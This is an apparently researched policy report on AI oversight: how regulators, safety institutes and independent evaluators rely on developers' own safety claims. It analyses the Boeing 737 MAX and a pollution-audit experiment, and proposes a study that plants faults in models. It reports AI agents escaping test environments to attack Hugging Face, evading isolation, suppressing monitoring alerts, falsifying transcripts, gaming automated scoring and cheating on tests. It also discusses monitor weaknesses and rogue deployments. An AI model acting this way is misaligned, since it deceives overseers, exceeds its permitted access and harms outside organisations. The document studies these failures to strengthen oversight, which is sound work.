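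Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. The first covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The questions about external evaluations matter most here, because the answers could show the Commission's AI Office which dangers outsiders had examined. But those answers come from the developers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act.

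In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the European Commission was building secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to depend solely on what providers told it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside developers, according to Martino Lena. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a completed evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act.

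Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. ENISA got access to Astra about a week after the model's launch. It got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April, although the company had agreed in principle in June. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new legal powers secured access. ENISA's tests give European officials some evidence of their own about cyberattacks, but the agency mainly wants to understand threats to Europe's security and isn't necessarily checking the claims in a developer's Model Report.

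The AI Act may also have a gap at the testing stage, when the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Many of a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which may come after months of testing. Signatories to the Code have acknowledged that they should manage risks during development too. But a company could argue that the Act does not require this, in which case officials would depend on its cooperation when outsiders know least about the model.

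### Institutes that test but don't license

The British government said in its 2023 founding paper for the AI Security Institute that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". It also said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe.

The American institute has been similarly modest. When CAISI's predecessor and the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, they called their findings "preliminary" and noted that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. These caveats are clear enough that a developer or regulator would have no excuse for treating such a test as clearance.

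An institute's findings can still carry some legal weight outside its own country. When developers identify risks under the European Code, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office or from initiatives it has endorsed, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. A developer that ignored a published British finding could have to explain why to the AI Office. This depends on the institutes sharing their findings, so the American order to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments matters outside the United States too.

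### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers the best-documented case of a regulator that delegated checks to a manufacturer and lost track of what it had delegated. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

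American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing paid the employees who checked on the FAA's behalf whether its designs met the agency's rules. The FAA kept the final decision to certify the aircraft and could choose which subjects to examine itself. As the project advanced, the FAA delegated more of the work, including work on the flight-control software MCAS. This was lawful, and the FAA had too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner.

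Many of the FAA's staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. In the original design, the software acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff learned of the change, but key certification engineers and the group that set pilot training requirements did not. That group agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

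In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the many simultaneous alarms that a real failure could set off.

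The US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing's management had lacked transparency and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the kind of fault that MCAS could cause and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

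The FAA's reliance on Boeing partly fits the definition of deference. The FAA reduced its own involvement because it expected Boeing's representatives to do the checking, and it didn't find out that MCAS had changed. But Boeing also concealed information. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. As with the Nimrod, better communication alone wouldn't have been enough, because some people who knew the truth had reasons not to share it.

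Lawmakers and regulators responded by limiting this reliance. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until it had reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would behave. European regulators, who had previously relied heavily on the FAA's certification, ran their own flight tests before allowing the aircraft back into service in January 2021.

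AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was. Boeing couldn't sell the MAX without a certificate, and its representatives had formal duties to the agency. AI developers don't need approval from any authority in the table above before releasing a model, and an outside evaluator's duties are mainly to the developer it has a contract with. Assessments go out of date in both fields. The FAA had formed its view of MCAS before Boeing changed the system, and AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft.

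### Learning about incidents afterwards

A government that doesn't test models may hear about a failure only when the developer reports it. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that its models had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. California has alleged that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, so the access may have happened well before OpenAI reported it.

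A reporting deadline could have shortened the wait, though not necessarily for Australia. Under the European Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU, but not to a foreign government whose computers a model has entered. California's 15-day rule might not have applied, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

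California has used older and broader laws instead. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

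IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

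Much of California's evidence in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack seems to come from OpenAI itself. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that 80 is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents during testing, not of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

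A state that uses a company's admissions against it is doing the opposite of deferring, but it still depends on what the company has noticed and has chosen or been compelled to disclose. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so it was not relying only on voluntary disclosure. Even so, according to the complaint, the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. The suit could also discourage other developers from counting their incidents so thoroughly, unless courts and regulators treat companies that hide failures more harshly than those that report them.

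The financial penalties look small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company far more.

### Should developers assess themselves?

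Critics compare self-assessment to students grading their own homework, and Brundage and colleagues note that the approach has a chequered record in many industries. A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product while its rivals release theirs. Its staff can bias the assessment without lying, by choosing an easier benchmark, stopping testing once the result looks good, or interpreting an ambiguous finding generously.

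The argument for relying on developers is that somebody has to produce the evidence, and they are best placed to do it because they have the model, its training history and millions of records of its use. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the technical expertise, capacity and agility to ensure high standards. Asking a developer to prove that its model is safe is also stricter than asking the government to prove that the model is dangerous. Cash.ch quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that describes its own system as very dangerous should obviously not put it on the market.

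A burden of proof has force only if somebody can reject the proof. Drug companies run and pay for most of the trials of their own medicines, but few people would call American drug approval mere self-assessment, because the regulator can reanalyse individual patients' data and inspect trial sites, and the company can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Under the European Code, by contrast, the developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later, but by then people are already using it.

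Defenders also point out that developers face penalties for false statements. These deter deliberate lies if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by lying. If a false statement saves a developer $10 million by avoiding a delay, and the authority has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to remove the incentive. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation falls far short, although damage to the company's reputation could add a lot. A European fine could be large enough. Under either law, checking more often would strengthen the deterrent, as would raising the fine.

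Liability does much less to prevent honest mistakes than to deter lying. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would react quickly to a fault, and many probably believed it. Similarly, a fine for lying wouldn't change the behaviour of a developer that sincerely thinks its tests would reveal a dangerous ability.

### When does delegation become deference?

An authority delegates lawfully only if it decides what it is handing over, keeps track of changes and tests a sample of what it is told. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Companies in these industries still do most of the daily checking, but they can't be sure which part an inspector will look at.

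The European Code requires developers to include in the Model Report at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The examples are meant to help officials interpret the results. Five may be enough to show that a test was badly designed, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, five random examples have about a 41 per cent chance of including a case. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the Office would need 299 examples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

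If a full report covered 40 evaluations, it would contain 200 examples, and the chance of seeing a problem that occurs in 1 per cent of all runs would rise to 87 per cent. But the developer draws the sample, so officials have to trust that it is random. The Office could avoid this by asking for a numbered list of runs and choosing the numbers itself, which would take almost no effort. The records would still come from the developer's own tests, though, and would miss whatever those tests miss.

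The Office would therefore also have to run tests itself, repeating some of the developer's and designing others. It wouldn't need to repeat them all. If it picked two of the 20 main safety claims in a report at random and tested them independently, each claim would have only a 10 per cent chance of being tested, but a developer that releases several models a year couldn't count on a weak claim escaping notice for long. The Office could also concentrate on claims that no outside evaluator had examined, such as those covered by the "similarly safe" exception.

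By this standard, American states that only receive documents haven't yet shown that they do more than defer, although a shortage of staff and legal powers may explain this equally well. The British and American institutes test claims themselves, but their results don't automatically reach an official who can act on them. Of these authorities, only the Commission has the legal power both to test a model and to restrict it. Whether it can check a sample of developers' claims in time to matter will depend partly on how soon it gets access to models, because after a five-month wait like the one for Mythos 5, a model could no longer be its developer's most capable.

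## When has one party caught what another missed?

Outside evaluators have caught several things that AI developers missed. METR has found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and errors in its safety arguments, and it corrected an early account of the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, the victim raised the alarm before the developer knew its models were responsible. METR's findings count against the idea that overseers simply trust one another, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a developer tests less because it expects an outsider to test later.

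### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the pilot report that METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage (harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative) by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible".

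Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, relying partly on its own tests of the model's behaviour. METR (2026) read the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted that the tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR reviewed the new version.

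Another Anthropic report from February concerned the danger that AI could automate AI research. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modestly better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

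METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that result established so little. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have counted as a no. Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic later asked those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask the 11 whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's statement about all 16 was inaccurate. METR expected the company to correct it.

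METR learned about the missing answer only through correspondence with Anthropic. Someone who read only the published report could not have found the error. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

METR had also objected that AI could dangerously accelerate research long before automating all of it. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more access, including a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

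In these reviews METR asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusions and pressed its objections after publication, which a deferring overseer would not have done. But in each of the three 2026 reviews described here, it ended up agreeing with Anthropic about the overall risk.

That agreement also rested partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR said in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In May it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. The reviews improved the argument for releasing the model but came too late to affect the release.

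### The survey of four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. It could read the raw reasoning of each company's most capable internal model. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

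METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR drew on its own tests, public sources and what the developers told it, so the developers had not missed all 44. A developer may know about its own incidents but is less likely to know that its rivals' models do the same things, and an evaluator with access to several companies can tell it.

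The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could quietly withdraw from the exercise before approving the use of its non-public information. A developer that disliked the findings could therefore have left without readers knowing why. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.

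### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. On 11 July, hundreds of the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the problem before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked this out on 20 July. In the week between, the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal checks did not stop them.

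Outside evaluators were poorly placed to notice. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release tests would not have covered it. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had published its pre-release evaluation of that model on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack began to develop.

METR and OpenAI had both noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on tests, and METR had warned about rogue deployments in May. The warnings did not lead to effective isolation. This would be a case of deference only if OpenAI expected somebody else to press the matter, and it isn't clear whether it did. OpenAI may instead have still been acting on the warnings, or have judged them less urgent than other work.

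### What six days at OpenAI added

OpenAI's technical report described plans to improve training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed these steps but thought the report mostly confirmed what people already knew. He also thought it contained little reflection on OpenAI's decisions or safety culture.

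Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee investigated the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained small falsified records of what an agent had done. Investigators normally rely on such transcripts, so even small falsifications matter for later checks.

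They also corrected the apparent motive. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, as are roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the set, according to ExploitGym. Removing the impossible exercises might have weakened this motive, but guarding the solutions more carefully would not have removed it.

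The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them another set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' work was an agent's name. If they had accepted the original selection, their report would have been less complete and probably less accurate.

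Their access still had serious limits. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though they could ask for more.

Much of METR's analysis also depended on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR acknowledged that it had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent". An outside evaluator that uses a developer's model to investigate that developer may share the model's blind spots, even if its staff are independent.

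OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded earlier incidents in training, where OpenAI has said agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May. The separate METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring covered part of what the investigation left out.

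METR had called in July for much deeper investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and search the training data, and expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but could not run the main model. They could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why training had led them to do it.

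### What developers caught themselves

OpenAI's own tests have stopped a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If OpenAI had been relying on outsiders to deal with this danger, it would probably not have run the tests or would have left others to act on the results.

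The timing makes the case harder to interpret. The decision came about two months after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when the company had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Sam Altman had also promised in September to admit outside evaluators. Expecting their scrutiny may have made OpenAI stricter, because people often prepare more carefully when they know someone will inspect their work.

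Anthropic's review of its own transcripts suggests that outsiders can prompt a developer to find what it has missed. The review began only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, before METR had analysed them.

Another problem lasted about a year despite outside reviews. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), contractor chats lacked safeguards against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. METR was reviewing other Anthropic reports during part of that period, but it said that it had not examined the February report's chapters on chemical and biological weapons and lacked the expertise to do so. This was a gap in coverage, and there is no sign that METR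 assumed somebody else had filled it.

### How much do the successes prove?

The METR reviews are good evidence that a second overseer can remain sceptical of the first. This matters because the laboratory experiments gave more reason to worry about the second overseer than the first. METR's staff did not defer as the students did to a nearly perfect robot, perhaps because the staff published under METR's name and had already found mistakes in Anthropic's work.

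But mutual deference also requires the developer to rely on the evaluator, and the reviews provide almost no evidence of whether it does. Anthropic might have designed a better or a worse survey if it had known that nobody outside the company would read the results. METR could judge the quality of the survey Anthropic ran, but not how the survey would have differed without an outside reviewer.

Published cases also overrepresent success. An evaluator that finds a flaw can announce it, and a developer that fixes the flaw can present this as proof that its oversight works. A danger that every overseer missed usually becomes public only if it causes harm. Companies can also hide embarrassing results when they have the right to redact findings, veto reviews or leave an exercise without announcing it. We could therefore infer little about evaluators' success rate from a list of ten flaws they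 caught, because we wouldn't know how many others they had missed.

Several of the checks also came after harm. METR went to OpenAI because agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because of an incident at a competitor. METR's March assessment at Anthropic is stronger evidence for layered checking because it was a pilot rather than a response to an incident. In July, a victim and a rival prompted the most important discoveries, and neither had a role in overseeing the developer concerned.

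### A study that could settle it

No published study compares how thoroughly a developer tests with and without an outside evaluator. The most convincing comparison would be an experiment in which several developers made copies of their models that they never intended to release, and an independent group planted known faults in them. One copy might falsify its test results under rare conditions, and another might have a gap in its filter for dangerous biology. Because the organisers would know how many faults there were, they could count the ones that everybody missed.

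A lottery would then decide what each internal safety team heard before it started work:

- Some teams would learn that nobody else would check the copy.
- Others would learn that an outside evaluator would check it next, without any details.
- A third group would also receive a list of what the evaluator planned to test.

All of these statements would be true, and the teams would have the same time, staff and tools. If deference occurs, teams that expect an evaluator should find fewer faults than teams working alone. If expecting scrutiny makes people more careful, those teams should find more. The third group would show whether a clear scope helps by directing the team's effort to faults the evaluator won't look for.

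The main measure should be the share of planted faults found, because the circuit board study showed that the effect can fail to show up in hours worked. The organisers should also keep each team's test plan, to see whether managers dropped whole subjects, and record whether the developer fixed the faults its team reported. To measure how much the outside evaluators defer to the developer, a second lottery could decide whether they see its conclusions before designing their own tests.

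The experiment would need to be fairly large. If teams working alone found 80 per cent of the faults and teams expecting an evaluator found 65 per cent, the organisers would need about 138 faults in each of these two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Faults in the same copy are not fully independent, because the same team searches for all of them. With ten faults per copy and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 27 copies. Four developers could split the work, each testing about 14 copies for these two groups and about seven more for the third.

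Even clear evidence of deference would not necessarily make outside evaluation a mistake. For example, a developer's team might miss 20 per cent of faults when it works alone and 35 per cent when it expects help. The evaluator would make up for the loss if it found at least 43 per cent of the faults the team missed. If it found half of them, the two parties together would catch 82.5 per cent of all faults, compared with 80 per cent for the developer working alone.

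Teams in such an experiment would know they were being studied and might take more care than usual. They also would not face the commercial pressure of a real release. A second study could therefore use the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, which start at different times and cover only some dangers. The first agreements largely leave out biological weapons, for example. If OpenAI's own alignment tests became less thorough after the evaluators arrived, but its tests for biological weapons did not, that would suggest deference.

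This comparison would be less conclusive than the experiment, because a change in OpenAI's priorities could produce the same pattern, but it would involve real models and real deadlines. Researchers would need the company's test plans and results from before the evaluators arrived, and records of why it later dropped any test.

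## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Who chooses and pays an evaluator affects how honest its reports are. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them and their readings were rechecked by other engineers. AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, so paying them differently would solve only part of the problem. Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can leave a danger unexamined because it assumes someone else will examine it.

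### How dependence feeds deference

An evaluator may depend on a developer for access, fees, or its next contract. A developer might invite an evaluator to test a model for deception but not to examine how staff monitor the model. The evaluator has reason to accept, because a narrow test is better than none and the developer might otherwise hire a less demanding rival.

The evaluator is protecting its position rather than deferring, but a regulator that hears about the independent test may defer to it and stop asking its own questions about monitoring.

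Developers currently choose who reviews them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute but promised another evaluator "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The evaluator it chose wasn't necessarily more lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

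A developer can influence an evaluator's report without paying for it. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Yet METR and Redwood Research told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But an official who reads the report quickly may rely on its tone when deciding how much more to ask.

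Protecting trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on the developers they evaluate. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, so the evaluator would rely on a single developer.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe less obvious ties between evaluators and AI companies. Evaluators often recruit from these companies, and the recruits may still own shares they can't yet sell. Other staff may hope to work for a company they are assessing.

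### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

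Under the old rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. This happened even though the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

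The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system, which had four parts, and left 240 in the old one:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
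- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants in the old system and found that its audits were unreliable. The auditors had reported that almost 85 per cent of readings met the legal limits, but the engineers found that only 56 per cent did. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported that 73 per cent of plants were just below the limit, while the engineers found that 19 per cent were.

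The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. So the firms' incentives mattered, and the result can't be due only to better auditors joining the reform.

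Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

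The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained above the limit. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had not been willing to act on them.

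Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide rule in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

Under the old system, the regulator thought the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, and the factories knew it, so this wasn't a case of mutual deference. In the experiments with pairs of inspectors, people sometimes relaxed when a colleague was also checking. But auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when a second party might repeat their work in a backcheck, probably because that party would compare the two sets of readings and the auditors' income could depend on the result.

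### What the experiment didn't separate

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and backchecks only as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no backchecks, and a lenient auditor would still attract more customers if plants chose their own auditors.

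There is weaker evidence about two parts of the reform. When the researchers began paying auditors in the reformed system for accuracy, the pollution those auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers introduced this pay for all of them at the same time, so something else could have changed too. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately at plants that had recently had a surprise visit, which tentatively suggests that backchecks helped on their own.

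Copying the package would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and they all measured the same pollutants. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only three organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, a lottery has few evaluators to choose from, and one of the three may already work for the developer. Gujarat could also close a factory that submitted no audit, whereas an American AI developer can usually refuse access to an evaluator it dislikes.

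An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for similar cases, such as a financial auditor learning a client's books. They note that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them in the market, but that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

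Backchecks would also be difficult because two AI evaluators can reasonably disagree about what to measure, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of the assurance company BABL AI says there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Paying evaluators to agree with one another could therefore reward them for sharing a weak method. It would be safer to check whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and how many planted faults it found.

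Central payment and backchecks seem easier to adopt in AI than random assignment, because they don't require many evaluators. But the Gujarat experiment provides no direct evidence that they would succeed without random assignment.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, as developers were promising to admit outsiders, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so the evaluators were partly writing their own rules. The letter sets five conditions:

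1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with expertise in different risks, and let them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
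4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that continues if they make such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A flat fee would satisfy it, but the evaluator could still hope for another contract, which is why the protected funding in the fourth condition matters. In Gujarat, the central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, and the factory couldn't dismiss the auditor.

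METR comes closest to meeting the funding conditions. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). With that much money, METR could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill, though it would still lose its access to that developer.

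Donors can create conflicts too. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an older essay by Leicht, observed that many prominent evaluators shared funders with the policy groups lobbying for more evaluations. This overlap gives opponents an easy argument, and an evaluator might hesitate to publish a result that undermines a policy its donors support. But it gives the evaluator little reason to flatter a developer.

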